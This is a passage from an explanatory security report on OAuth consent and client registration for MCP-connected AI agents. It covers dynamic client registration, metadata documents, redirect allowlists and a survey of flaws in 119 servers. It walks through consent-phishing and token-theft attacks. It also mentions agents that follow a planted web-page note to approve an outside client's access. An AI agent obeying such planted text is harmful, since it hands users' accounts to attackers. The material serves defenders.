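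In Hossen's experiments, described earlier, a short note on a web page was enough to make agents approve an outside application's request.

One remedy is to require something that an agent controlling only the web page can't provide, such as a fingerprint. When a person uses a passkey, the device signs a challenge from the website. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains that the signed data includes one flag for user presence and another for user verification. The first usually means that someone touched the device, and the second that they also gave a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An authorisation server could require fresh verification for each new client and check the user verification flag before issuing a code.

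The signature would show that a person took part, but not that she had read the consent screen. Ana might touch the sensor because her agent told her it needed to sign in. A PIN is weaker evidence that a person took part if the agent can type into the device's own prompts. The server should require this step only for new clients and wider permissions, so that it stays rare.

The server could instead send the request to Ana's phone, which the agent doesn't control. This would also suit agents that work for hours without her. OAuth was designed for users who are present to consent, but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that agents often act long after their user's last session, so approval requests have to reach the user outside a session. The phone would need to show which client made the request and what access it would get. Even then, Ana might approve a request that Mallory had started, as happens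 in device-code phishing.

A third approach is to give the agent its own identity. *AI Identity* describes a model in which a service verifies the agent separately instead of accepting the user's relationship with the service as proof. In an OAuth token exchange, one token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, according to *Agent Authenticator*. A service that can identify requests from an agent can let it read a calendar but not approve new clients.

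This works only if the agent signs in as itself, because while it uses Ana's session, the service receives only her cookies. Running the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to any of her accounts would remove that problem, but she would then have to grant the agent access to each service it needs.

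## Deciding which client is asking, 2025 to 2026

A consent screen can only be as accurate as the server's information about the client. With dynamic client registration (DCR), the client supplies that information itself. Any program can register, choose its own name, logo and redirect URI, and receive a valid client ID.

### What Mallory can register

Suppose that the calendar company's authorisation server accepts registrations from anyone. Mallory sends it this request:

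```
POST /register
Host: login.calendar.example
Content-Type: application/json

{ "client_name":   "Assistant",
  "logo_uri":      "https://assistant.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant-login.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none" }
```

The server replies with a client ID:

```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created

{ "client_id":     "c-9350",
  "client_name":   "Assistant",
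  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant-login.example/callback"] }
```

Mallory owns `assistant-login.example`. He copied the name and logo from Ana's real assistant, and the server had nothing to check them against. When Ana follows his link, she may see this:

```
[Assistant's logo]

Assistant wants to use your calendar

It will be able to:
    read your appointments

[ Cancel ]    [ Allow ]
```

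The real assistant's page would look the same. Exact matching only confirms that the code will go to the address Mallory registered. Parecki (2026) argues in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that a server using DCR cannot detect such an impersonation. The redirect URI is the only clue to who is behind the client, and this page doesn't show it.

This is consent phishing, but it takes the attacker less preparation. hi120ki points out in *Weaponize the MCP* that on Google Cloud, a developer who wants access to people's Google accounts has to supply a company name, a domain, contact details and a privacy policy. An operator with open registration has none of these details, so it can't easily trace who registered a fraudulent client. If it disables the client, Mallory can register another with a single request.

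Honest clients create so many registrations that fraudulent ones are harder to find. Each installation of an agent usually registers separately, and the server has no way to determine which old registrations are safe to delete. If it deletes one that Ana's client still uses, she gets an error page. The server can't send her back to a client whose registration is gone, so the client isn't notified of the error. According to Parecki, clients therefore tend to register again at every sign-in, which adds more records. Upstash, a cloud database company that runs an MCP server, complains that the code editor Cursor has registered repeatedly instead of reusing its ID.

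### Text and addresses that the client supplies

The server displays a stranger's text on the page where Ana's click grants access, so it has to treat every field as potentially hostile:

| Field | Possible attack | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| `client_name` | A script inside the name | Escape the text, so that the browser displays it and doesn't run it |
| `client_uri` | A `javascript:` address behind the link to the developer's site | Accept only `http` and `https` |
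| `logo_uri` | An image that changes after someone has reviewed it | Download the image, check it and serve its own copy |
| `redirect_uris` | An address type that runs code or opens a file | Accept only the types it has decided to support |

Sample code in Cloudflare's guide replaces the five characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so `<script>` becomes `&lt;script&gt;`. It also discards any address that isn't `http` or `https`, which rules out `javascript:`, `data:` and `file:`.

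The Model Context Protocol has stricter rules for redirect URIs, which must use HTTPS or point to `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. In practice, some agents also use a private scheme. For example, the registration Upstash shows for Cursor contains a loopback address and one beginning with `cursor://`. A server that accepts private schemes should permit them one by one. Even then, another program on the same device may claim the same scheme.

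Escaping a client's name keeps it from running as code but not from misleading users, as "Assistant (approved by Calendar)" could. The IETF draft *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) therefore lets servers show only the hostname of a client that nobody has reviewed, without its name or logo.

### A web address as the client ID

That draft defines the Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), which Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed for MCP in July 2025. The social network Bluesky already used the method. The client doesn't register. Its maker publishes a file like this one, and the file's address is the client ID:

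```
{ "client_id":     "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name":   "Assistant",
  "client_uri":    "https://assistant.example",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"] }
```

When Ana connects the assistant to her calendar, the flow runs like this:

1. The assistant reads the authorisation server's description and finds `client_id_metadata_document_supported` set to `true`.
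2. It sends Ana's browser to the server with the file's address as the `client_id`, and its callback as the `redirect_uri`.
3. The server checks the form of the ID. It must begin with `https://` and include a path, and it can't contain a user name, a fragment or the `..` that means "up one level".
4. The server downloads the file, unless it has a recent copy.
5. It compares the `client_id` inside the file with the address it used. They must be identical as strings, so Mallory can't use a file that the assistant's maker published for some other purpose.
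6. It compares the `redirect_uri` in the request with the list in the file. The usual exception for loopback ports applies.
7. It shows Ana the consent screen, with the client's name and hostname.

If the download or a check on the file fails, the server shows Ana an error and doesn't redirect her. The server may store her approval, but under the draft that approval applies only to the same client ID and protected service, so an approval for her calendar can't be reused for her email.

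Mallory can no longer combine the assistant's client ID with his own redirect address. If he sends that ID with `https://assistant-login.example/callback`, the server refuses because the address isn't in the file. He can publish his own file with the assistant's name and logo, but his client ID then begins with `https://assistant-login.example/`.

The file is public, so it can't contain a secret, but it can list a public key. The client can then sign its token requests with the matching private key. This lets a client that runs on its maker's own server prove its identity without registering anywhere.

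### What control of a domain proves

CIMD proves that whoever published the file controlled what that web address returned. Usually this means they control the domain, but a careless site can let others control the response. If the assistant's site builds the file from the request and includes any redirect URI added to the end of the address, Mallory could create a client ID on the real domain that sends codes to him. The draft forbids clients to build the file from untrusted input for this reason. A site that lets users upload files could have the same weakness.

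If the assistant's maker lets its domain expire, the next owner can publish a file at the old address and take over the client's identity. Servers may still have people's approvals of that client on record. Parecki and Smith let each server decide whether a change to the file, such as a new redirect URI, should cancel old approvals.

None of this shows that a client's publisher has good intentions, since an attacker can buy a domain too. *Letting users trust their own MCP clients, without opening a phishing hole* (Loginov, 2026) adds that the file identifies the publisher but doesn't show that a particular user meant to connect the client.

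The server can use the domain to decide how to treat a client. It can block a domain and every client on it, whereas Mallory can get around a block on a DCR client by sending another registration request. It can also check how old the domain is and warn about new ones. The draft also suggests an extra warning for the first 100 people who approve a client. That would slow down an attack, though Mallory could supply the 100 approvals himself if accounts are free. The warning would also discourage the first users of a legitimate but unknown agent.

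These policies are optional. Parecki concedes that a server accepting metadata documents from any domain is about as exposed to impersonation as one that uses DCR.

### Making the server fetch an attacker's address

With CIMD, the authorisation server downloads a file from an address that a stranger has put in a request. As with the flaw in the Spring AI security package, Mallory could use this to reach machines on a private network, an attack called server-side request forgery. Even if he never sees the reply, a simple request can trigger an action on some internal systems, and differences in timing or error messages can reveal which machines exist.

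The draft contains several rules against it:

- The server must not fetch anything from private or otherwise reserved IP addresses. This also covers the addresses inside the file, such as the logo's.
- It must not follow redirects automatically, because a public address could forward it to a private one.
- It should stop reading after a set amount, with 5 kilobytes as the recommended limit.
- It should fetch only address types it knows.

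The first rule has to apply to the IP address that the server actually connects to, because Mallory controls the DNS records for his domain and could change them between the check and the download. The Model Context Protocol blog also calls for a time limit, so that a slow reply can't tie up the server.

The downloads also reduce privacy slightly, because the file's host can infer from each one that somebody is probably signing in. A server that keeps a copy for a while reveals less and puts less load on the host, but takes longer to detect changes to the file.

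### Programs that borrow a local client's identity

CIMD gives much less protection to agents that run on Ana's own machine, because any program there can still collect a code sent to a loopback address. Suppose that the assistant also has a desktop version, and that Mallory persuades Ana to install a "calendar widget" he has written:

1. The widget opens a port on her laptop.
2. It sends her browser to the authorisation server with the desktop assistant's real client ID and a loopback redirect URI.
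3. The server downloads the real file, and every check passes.
4. Ana sees the assistant's real name and domain, and approves.
5. Her browser delivers the code to the widget, which redeems it with its own PKCE verifier.

Looking up the hostname wouldn't help Ana, because it is genuine. Model Context Protocol's security rules acknowledge that metadata documents alone can't prevent this.

The attack is harder for Mallory than sending a link, because Ana has to run his program. A program on her laptop may also have easier ways to do harm, such as reading the assistant's stored tokens. But if Ana approves the request and the server issues a refresh token, Mallory can keep using her calendar after she has deleted the widget.

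Phone operating systems provide better evidence of which app is making a request. They let an app claim an HTTPS address that belongs to its maker, and they can attest that the app is genuine. The maker's server can check that attestation and confirm the app's identity to the authorisation server. Parecki notes that desktop systems currently offer neither feature, so other software can still impersonate a desktop agent.

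In 2025 the Model Context Protocol blog proposed signed software statements for desktop agents. Ana would sign in to the assistant maker's own service, which would issue a short-lived signed statement for the desktop program to show to the authorisation server. Mallory's widget could still deceive the maker's service by imitating that sign-in, but the extra step would make the attack harder. The DCR standard already had a field for such statements, but Parecki says the standard never specified how to create them or what they should contain.

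### The MCP rules from 2025 to July 2026

MCP moved from DCR to metadata documents in two steps:

| Version of the specification | CIMD | DCR |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Not included | Recommended |
| 25 November 2025 | Recommended ("SHOULD") | Optional ("MAY") |
| 28 July 2026 | Recommended ("SHOULD") | Optional ("MAY") and deprecated |

The July 2026 version still allows DCR, but its registration page recommends CIMD for new software and keeps DCR for authorisation servers that don't support CIMD. A client that finds neither method should ask the user to enter a client ID by hand. The working draft of the Model Context Protocol's next version gives DCR the same role. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that a 12-month deprecation policy came with the July release, which suggests DCR will stay in the specification until at least mid-2027.

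A server that adds CIMD but leaves open registration (DCR) running gains little protection against impersonation, because Mallory chooses how his client identifies itself and will choose DCR. The operator has to close open registration or trust self-registered clients less than those whose domain it has checked.

The July rules for metadata documents also cover what the user sees. The authorisation server must clearly display the hostname of the redirect URI. If a client has only `localhost` addresses, the server should add a warning, and it may demand further proof of the client's identity. Parecki and Smith's draft recommends showing a different hostname, the one in the client ID. A server should show both, because they answer different questions. For the desktop assistant, the page might look like this:

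```
"Assistant" wants to use your calendar

Client ID from:    assistant.example
Access goes to:    a program on this computer (127.0.0.1)

Any program on this computer can use this name.
Continue only if you have just started this connection.

[ Cancel ]    [ Allow ]
```

The warning will appear often, so people may soon stop reading it. Even the example client in the Model Context Protocol's registration rules would trigger it, because its document lists only local addresses.

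By contrast, hi120ki considers local addresses normal for MCP and advises operators to watch for clients whose address is on a separate server. Both pieces of advice make sense because they guard against different attackers. An attacker who can only send links needs an address he controls on the internet, while a local address is useful mainly to an attacker with a program on Ana's machine.

Some services already show users where the redirect leads. Buildkite, a service for building software, displays the client's name and redirect URL and lets the user confirm or refuse before it completes the flow, according to its *Remote MCP Server sessions refresh automatically and add a redirect confirmation step*. Buildkite warns developers that clients that automate the redirect must allow for the extra page.

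### How far servers have changed

In January 2026, two months after MCP began to recommend CIMD, Obsidian Security reported that 3 of the 78 MCP authorisation servers it had tested (4%) supported CIMD. That count predates the deprecation of DCR, so the share has probably grown.

Some large clients already support metadata documents. Zuplo's *ChatGPT connectors and apps*, a compatibility guide last checked on 31 July 2026, says ChatGPT prefers a metadata document where the server accepts one. ChatGPT's client ID is then an address on `chatgpt.com`, and it can sign its token requests.

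Other services never opened registration. Cloudflare's *Static OAuth client credentials for MCP server portals* (2026) names Slack and GitHub as companies whose MCP servers didn't support DCR at the end of July. Administrators of Cloudflare's portals, which give staff access to a company's MCP servers, have to register a client with such a service by hand and enter the client's ID and secret.

Frequent changes to the rules may also have slowed adoption. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. The fallback to DCR has a similar effect, because it lets clients keep working with servers that haven't changed.

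### Lists of permitted redirect addresses

An operator that keeps DCR can limit the danger in other ways, all of which reduce the freedom to connect any agent to any service:

| Measure | Who decides | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's list of redirect addresses | The service | They can't connect an unlisted agent |
| A list for each user | The user | They have to add their agent's address first |
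| Limited scopes for self-registered clients | The service | Unreviewed agents can't do sensitive tasks |
| Enterprise-managed authorisation | Their employer | They can't approve agents themselves |

If the operator lists the allowed addresses, Mallory can still call his client "Assistant", but he can't register his own address. The name on the consent screen matters less if every code goes to an address the operator has checked. Loginov gives the example of the database company pgEdge, whose MCP server lets clients register themselves but by default accepts only Claude's callback and two loopback addresses.

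A list of permitted redirect addresses doesn't block every attack. Loopback entries allow any program on the user's machine. A permitted site may have an open redirector, or may fail to check that the same user started and finished the connection. Mallory could then use an ordinary account on that site for the cross-user session fixation described earlier.

Developers have had to ask on support forums for their redirect addresses to be allowed. Square restricted its redirect addresses after the reports of account takeover, and in late November 2026 its developer forum listed eight threads titled "MCP Allowlist Request" with dates only three days apart. In *Requesting redirect URI allowlist for MCP DCR* (2026), a company whose customers build AI agents asks the customer-service platform Intercom to allow its callback address, after Intercom's server refused the registration with a message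 to contact support. Parwez (2025) asked on Atlassian's community forum whether there was a process for adding a domain to its list and was told there was none.

Lists of allowed redirect addresses can also break agents that used to work. A Cursor update made the editor send three redirect URIs with each registration, one of them a new `localhost` address. An operator whose list lacked the new address reported in *MCP Server Regression*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that registration had stopped working. Servers that required every address to be on the list rejected the whole request, even though the other two were listed.

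An operator can't always solve this by asking the client to adapt. Loginov describes a June 2026 report that some organisations with strict lists couldn't sign in from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the host and path of its local callback are fixed. Anthropic closed the report as "not planned" in July, according to Blanco's *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click* (2026).

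Closed registration can push people towards less secure methods. An application without a registered client at GitHub has to use a personal access token, a credential that the user creates and pastes into the application. This is much like giving an application a password, as people did before OAuth, though a token can have narrower permissions.

### A list for each user

In November 2026 Stream Vessel, a service through which agents can read, write and delete files in a customer's own cloud storage, published another approach. Its operator keeps a list of well-known clients, and each user can add up to ten redirect addresses for their own account. Suppose Ana has written an agent that runs at `https://agent.ana.example`:

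1. She signs in to her account and adds `https://agent.ana.example/callback` to her trusted addresses.
2. Her agent registers. The server accepts any address at this stage, because it doesn't yet know who will use the client.
3. The agent sends her browser to the authorisation address, and the server signs her in.
4. The server looks for the redirect URI on the operator's list and on hers. It finds the address on hers and continues.

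Mallory can still register a client, but if he sends Ana a link, the server won't find his address on either list. Adding the address to his own account doesn't help him, because the server checks the list of the person who has signed in.

The check has to come after sign-in, as Blanco reports it does in Stream Vessel. Until then, the server must not redirect anyone to the registered address, even to report an error.

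The list lets Ana make the decision while she is setting up an agent, rather than when a consent screen appears unexpectedly, which should make mistakes less likely. But Mallory could send her "setup instructions" that tell her to add his address, and an agent working in her signed-in browser could add it for her. The settings page therefore needs the same protection against forged requests and framing as the consent screen, and perhaps a fresh sign-in. Users also have to understand what a redirect address is, which is reasonable to expect of someone who has written an agent but less so of someone who has only subscribed to one.

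### Smaller permissions for unknown clients

An operator can also let any client register itself but restrict what it can do. hi120ki recommends limiting self-registered clients to a fixed list of scopes, which would exclude password changes, money transfers and sensitive personal data unless MCP needs them. A bank could let an unknown agent read exchange rates but require manual registration before it could make a payment.

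This limits the damage after a user has been deceived, which the address lists can't do. It works poorly where the ordinary permission is sensitive. Ana's calendar may reveal her medical appointments, but a calendar agent has to read appointments to be useful. hi120ki also suggests limiting how many clients one internet address can register, and keeping a list of callback addresses already used for phishing. Both make large campaigns harder to run, but an attacker who targets one person needs only one registration and one new domain.

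### Moving the approval to an administrator

Companies can have an administrator approve clients instead of leaving the decision to each user. Metadata documents already make this easier because they give a client the same ID everywhere, so an administrator can approve `https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json` before any employee opens the assistant. With DCR, the ID doesn't exist until the program registers, so the administrator can't approve it in advance.

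Enterprise-managed authorisation goes further and removes the consent screen. Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, wrote that he had wanted rules that would work for large organisations as well as hobbyists. The method, also called Cross App Access, shifts authorisation from the individual to the organisation, as Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) puts it. If Ana's employer uses it for her work calendar, the connection runs like this:

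1. Ana signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to the calendar on her behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's rules. If they allow the connection, it returns a short-lived signed statement that names Ana, the assistant and the calendar's authorisation server.
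4. The assistant presents the statement to that server, which checks the signature and issues a token.

The calendar's server doesn't send a code through Ana's browser, and she has no "Allow" button that Mallory could hide or disguise. If he sends her a link in the name of his own client, the request fails because the identity provider has no rule permitting that client. The employer also has to turn off the ordinary consent flow for work accounts, or Mallory can use that instead.

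One wrong rule from the administrator can give a malicious client access to a whole department without any employee seeing a request. An employee who finds a useful new agent has to wait for approval. The method also needs an organisation with an identity provider and services that support it. Ana's personal calendar has neither an administrator nor such an identity provider, so she still has to judge each request there from what the consent screen shows.

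## What tests of deployed agent servers found, 2025 to 2026

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by picking a particular product and looking for a way in, so their findings show that the mistakes happen but not how often. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a survey of MCP servers on the open internet. They tested 119 servers and reported that every one had at least one flaw in how it handled sign-in and consent.

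### How 28,715 addresses became 119 servers

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for traces that MCP software leaves in its replies, such as a header named `mcp-session-id`. After excluding ordinary web pages, they had 28,715 distinct addresses. A script tried to open an MCP connection to each address and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

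Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without signing in. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which any visitor could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

The researchers needed a client ID at every server they tested, and registering by hand at each one would have taken too long. They therefore kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration (DCR), 46% of those with OAuth. They then removed 999 of these:

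| Reason for removal | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another server | 387 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 |
| Connection or program failure | 207 |
| Advertised registration address didn't exist | 50 |
| No authentication needed after all | 32 |
| Sent the browser back at once, without any user interaction | 7 |

The researchers excluded the last seven servers because they had no complete OAuth flow to examine. If those servers were returning working codes for real accounts, they skipped consent entirely and were among the worst in the survey. They may instead have been demonstrations with no accounts.

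### The nine tests

The researchers connected to each server from Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor. They watched the traffic with Burp Suite, a program that sits between client and server and can change requests on the way. An extension they wrote pieced together each sign-in from its separate messages. At an MCP proxy, it also separated the agent's request from the proxy's own request to the upstream server.

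| Flaw | How the researchers tested for it | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any redirect URI at registration | Registered a client with an outside address | 114 (96%) |
| Weak PKCE | Removed the challenge, or switched to the "plain" option | 81 (68%) |
| Doesn't show the redirect URI at consent | Opened test links and looked at the page | 72 (61%) |
| Doesn't enforce the registered address | Changed the redirect URI in a request | 28 (24%) |
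| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | Put an invented ID in a request | 12 (10%) |
| Proxy omits PKCE upstream | Compared the proxy's two requests | 12 (10%) |
| Accepts the same code twice | Redeemed a used code again | 6 (5%) |
| Trusts an altered `state` | Changed the return address inside it | 7 (6%) |
| Missing or predictable `state` | Inspected the recorded traffic | 3 (3%) |

Of the 28 servers that didn't enforce the registered redirect address, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist or an IP address written as a single decimal number.

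The researchers checked all 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54. Most false alarms arose because the program followed only five redirects and missed checks that came later. The nine counts add up to 335, but the study reports 325, so at least one of its figures is slightly wrong. The researchers used their own accounts and didn't use any attack to access real users' data.

### What "every server" covers

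The result depends heavily on treating open registration as a flaw. A server open to agents from unknown developers has to accept redirect addresses that its operator doesn't know in advance, and the March 2025 MCP specification recommended dynamic client registration (DCR) for registering such agents.

Servers that respond the same way at registration can carry very different risks. HERE's *Dynamically register a MCP client*, developer documentation from a mapping company, says that the service accepts any HTTPS address at registration and requires an exact match later. Mallory could register there and try to deceive Ana. Panther, which makes security monitoring software, also waits to check the address. After the user has signed in and approved, its server issues a code only if the address is on a list of trusted hosts. If the list is empty, nobody gets a code. A test that looked only at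 registration would count both servers as flawed, although Mallory could collect a code only from HERE's.

Even without counting open registration, at least 102 of the 119 servers in the survey (about 86%) had a security flaw. These servers had weak PKCE, a consent page that did not show the redirect URI, or both.

The choice of servers limits the finding more. The researchers picked the 1,118 servers because they had an address for dynamic client registration (DCR), so the sample leaves out services that never opened registration, such as GitHub and Slack. For the same reason, the sample can't show that developers choose DCR by default, though the study's discussion treats it as evidence that they do. The two search engines can also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which large services commonly use.

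The other exclusions could bias the result in either direction. The 316 servers with strict access controls may have had more careful operators than the rest, while the 207 that didn't work may have had less careful ones. The survey also counts each server once, regardless of how many users it has. It is good evidence that public MCP servers with open registration tend to lack several recommended checks, but it can't support an estimate for MCP servers in general, let alone for the share of users at risk.

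### Deceiving Ana, or only getting her to click

If a server's only fault is that it accepts any address at registration, Mallory still has to deceive Ana. He can register a client called "Assistant" and send her a link, but she has to approve it on the consent screen. (A click alone can still take her to a phishing page, if the server redirects automatically after an error or a refusal.)

The deception is easier on the 72 servers that didn't show the redirect URI, because the consent page doesn't reveal where the code is going. Of the 119 servers, 114 let Mallory register any address he likes, so at least 67 have both weaknesses. On the 12 servers that accepted an invented client ID, he can also make up an ID that resembles a familiar application's.

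Two other flaws can remove the need for deception:

- At the 15 servers that accepted a different domain, Mallory can send Ana a request with her real assistant's client ID and his own redirect address. If the server remembers her approval of the assistant, one click is enough.
- At the seven servers that trusted an altered `state`, he can put his own return address in a link to the upstream server. One click is again enough if that server remembers her approval of the proxy.

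Of the 81 proxies in the sample, 40 carried routing information inside `state`, and seven of those left it unprotected. One of the seven let agents manage databases.

Between 15 and 22 of the 119 servers (13% to 18%) had at least one of these two flaws, depending on how far the groups overlap. That share is much smaller than the headline suggests, but still large for a fault that can expose an account. The 13 servers that accepted only smaller changes are more like the large providers in the 2023 study, where an attacker also needed a leak on the client's own site.

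More servers could be open to a one-click attack than the survey counted, because it didn't cover every way to carry one out. None of the nine tests checked whether a proxy reused an approval for a different client. The researchers did open links taken from the middle of a sign-in, which is how the attack on Square's server worked, but they grouped the results with missing redirect URIs under "consent page bypass". The 72 may therefore include servers whose consent page an attacker could skip entirely, but the researchers didn't report how many.

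### What weak PKCE adds

The figure of 81 servers with weak PKCE is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a document-editing server that accepted a different redirect domain and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could change the redirect address in a link and remove the PKCE challenge, then redeem the code without a verifier once the victim approved.

An exact comparison of the redirect URI would have stopped that attack, but requiring PKCE wouldn't have, because the attacker writes the link and can supply his own code challenge.

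Optional PKCE does more harm in the calendar swap, where Mallory makes Ana's assistant redeem a code for his calendar. If the server lets Mallory start his connection without a challenge, his code isn't tied to a verifier. The server may then ignore the verifier that Ana's assistant sends, which leaves the assistant unprotected if it relies on PKCE instead of checking `state`. The researchers recommend that servers refuse every request without a challenge. Operators should make this change because it is small, but on those of the 15 servers that accept any domain, they should fix the address comparison first.

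### Defaults in the official SDK

Developers often build servers from ready-made software, and its settings may help to explain why so many servers accept any address. Waizel, Aviv and colleagues (2025), in *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft*, examined version 1.10.1 of Anthropic's software development kit for the network security company Cato Networks. By default, it let clients register any redirect URI. It also sent this header with replies from its registration, authorisation and token addresses:

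```
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *
```

A browser normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's replies. This header lifts the restriction for every site. The Cato researchers built a page that used both defaults against a company's MCP server:

1. A developer who is already signed in through the company's single sign-on opens the attacker's page.
2. The page registers a client with the company's server, giving a redirect URI on the attacker's domain, and reads the new client ID from the reply.
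3. It starts an authorisation request for this client, and the developer "unknowingly grants authorization".
4. It exchanges the resulting code for an access token and sends the token to the attacker.

The token stolen in the demonstration gave full access to the developer's repositories on Bitbucket, a service for storing source code, including permission to change them. Waizel and colleagues also describe, but did not demonstrate, how an attacker could alter a company's build scripts so that its own systems would sign a malicious update and deliver it to customers. They compare this with the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

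The report is vague about the third step, saying in one place that a single visit to the page is enough and in another that the victim grants access without realising it. If the server shows a proper consent page for each new client, the developer can refuse.

The header adds little protection on a public server, where Mallory could register a client from his own computer. It matters more on an internal server, which he can't reach directly but could reach through the developer's browser.

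Cato reported the problem on 8 July 2025. In September, Anthropic replied that it matched the "confused deputy" problem already described in the MCP specification, and that clearer guidance and better defaults were on the way. Cato itself says that the software operates as designed and that there is no production vulnerability, which seems inconsistent with the report's title. Developers can close both gaps by listing the redirect hosts and websites they permit. But many developers never change a default, so the software's makers can protect far more servers by making the safe setting the default.

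Half a year after the Cato report, Zhou and colleagues found open registration on nearly every server they tested. They suggest that developers adopt it because ready-made OAuth software offers it. They don't report which software each server used, so a link to this kit is plausible but unproven.

### Open registration on its own: Coroot

Coroot, an open-source program for monitoring computer systems, had the most common flaw in the survey, and no second weakness made it worse. According to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026), the flaw's official record, anyone could register a client with any properly formed redirect URI. An attacker could then take over the MCP session of a signed-in user who approved the attacker's client.

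The flaw has a severity score of 7.0 out of 10 (high). The attack requires the user's active participation, according to the same record, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has assessed that attackers can't readily automate it. Both findings are consistent with a high score, because the score mainly reflects how easily an outsider can launch the attack and what they gain if it works, not how many people would approve the client.

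Seven of the nine catalogue entries that Zhou and colleagues obtained were also for open registration. One was for a server that gives programming agents access to a company's error reports. So although accepting any redirect address isn't a takeover by itself, the people who catalogue software flaws treat it as a vulnerability. Operators have some reason to agree, because users are poor at spotting deceptive clients. But the records for these flaws describe a risk that operators take on by opening registration, and a milder form of that risk remains even if the consent page is perfect.

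### Three large services

On 1 December 2026, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, announced findings at three services far larger than most that a search engine for exposed machines is likely to find. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* describes them as a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, which together serve hundreds of millions of users. Salt informed all three, and they asked it not to name them.

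Each service let strangers register clients, and each had a different second weakness. Together these could let an attacker into the account of a signed-in user who clicked one malicious link:

- A faulty redirect check could send authorisation codes to an attacker's server.
- An attacker's site could submit the consent request, as in the forged click on "Allow" described earlier.
- The service applied an existing approval of its official AI integration to a malicious application.

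Of the weaknesses that could be combined with open registration, the redirect weakness is the least obviously useful to Mallory, because a client he registers can normally name his own address. It would help him at a service that lets anyone register but restricts redirect addresses, because he could get around the restriction by fooling the check.

The attacker could have used the MCP server to reach business files, advertising tools or payment functions, depending on the service, with the user's existing access. Yaniv Balmas, who leads research at Salt Security, said that MCP hadn't created a new OAuth vulnerability but had changed "who gets to take part in the OAuth flow."

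A forged or reused approval is of little use to an attacker who has no client to be approved. Salt recommends restricting registration to known clients, which would have stopped all three attacks at the first step. It also recommends fixing the weaknesses themselves by matching redirect addresses exactly and tying each approval to one client. An operator that only restricted registration would still be exposed to a malicious developer who had passed its review.

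The Salt cases show that forged approvals and reused approvals, neither of which Zhou and colleagues tested for in their survey, occur at companies with large security teams and a lot to lose. They also show that popular services can have the same flaws as small ones. Salt found serious flaws in three services, but the announcement as reported doesn't say how many it examined, so the rate is unknown.

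### Framing, and whether servers are improving

None of this work tested protection against clickjacking. The survey's nine tests don't cover the headers that forbid framing, and the flaws at Coroot, in the SDK and at Salt's three services don't involve them. MCP requires this protection for a proxy's consent page, and it would be one of the easier rules to check, because a tester who reaches the page only has to read the headers sent with it. Testing whether an "Allow" button resists a badly timed double-click would take more work, since a script on the page controls that.

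The survey also can't show whether servers are getting safer, because it is a single count made before the MCP rules of July 2026. Dhamsania finds five stages in the protocol's authentication rules since 2024. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such rapid change may explain some of the uneven results, but they don't report when each server went online or which version of the rules it followed. A server with weak PKCE might therefore be an old one that nobody has updated or a new one whose developer skipped a step, and these problems need different fixes.

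Later findings don't show a trend either. Salt looked for ways to break into a few large services, while Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on many servers. The severity of Salt's December findings therefore doesn't show whether the average server had improved since May. Repeating the nine tests on the same 119 servers would measure any change directly.

### Whether attackers have used these flaws

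The public record to early December 2026 appears to contain demonstrations of attacks on MCP consent, but no confirmed victims. In EconoTimes's report of its announcement, Salt doesn't say that anyone had exploited the flaws or that any user had lost data. CISA's 28 August assessment of the Coroot flaw records a proof of concept and no known attacks. Obsidian Security found the flaw in Square's server through its own research, and Cato found the SDK flaw the same way.

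Attackers have exploited software connected with MCP. LiteLLM, a single gateway through which applications reach many AI models, had a flaw that let attackers bypass its MCP authentication. Pentest-Tools' *LiteLLM < 1.84.0* (2026) reports that the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. This isn't consent abuse, because an authentication bypass doesn't depend on a user's approval, but it suggests that attackers have noticed MCP.

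Attackers also know how to profit from OAuth approvals elsewhere, as the EvilTokens campaign against Microsoft accounts showed. An attacker who can buy a kit for Microsoft accounts has less reason to study individual MCP servers, many of which have few users. That could change as agents gain access to more valuable accounts. Some may already have it, judging by the payments company in Salt's report.

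The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) notes that EvilTokens never produced a sign-in that looked like an intrusion. An attack through an MCP server would be at least as hard to notice, because the attacker's later requests look like those of any other agent. The server's operator has a better chance of finding one, because it can compare the redirect addresses recorded for self-registered clients with the clients its users say they connected.
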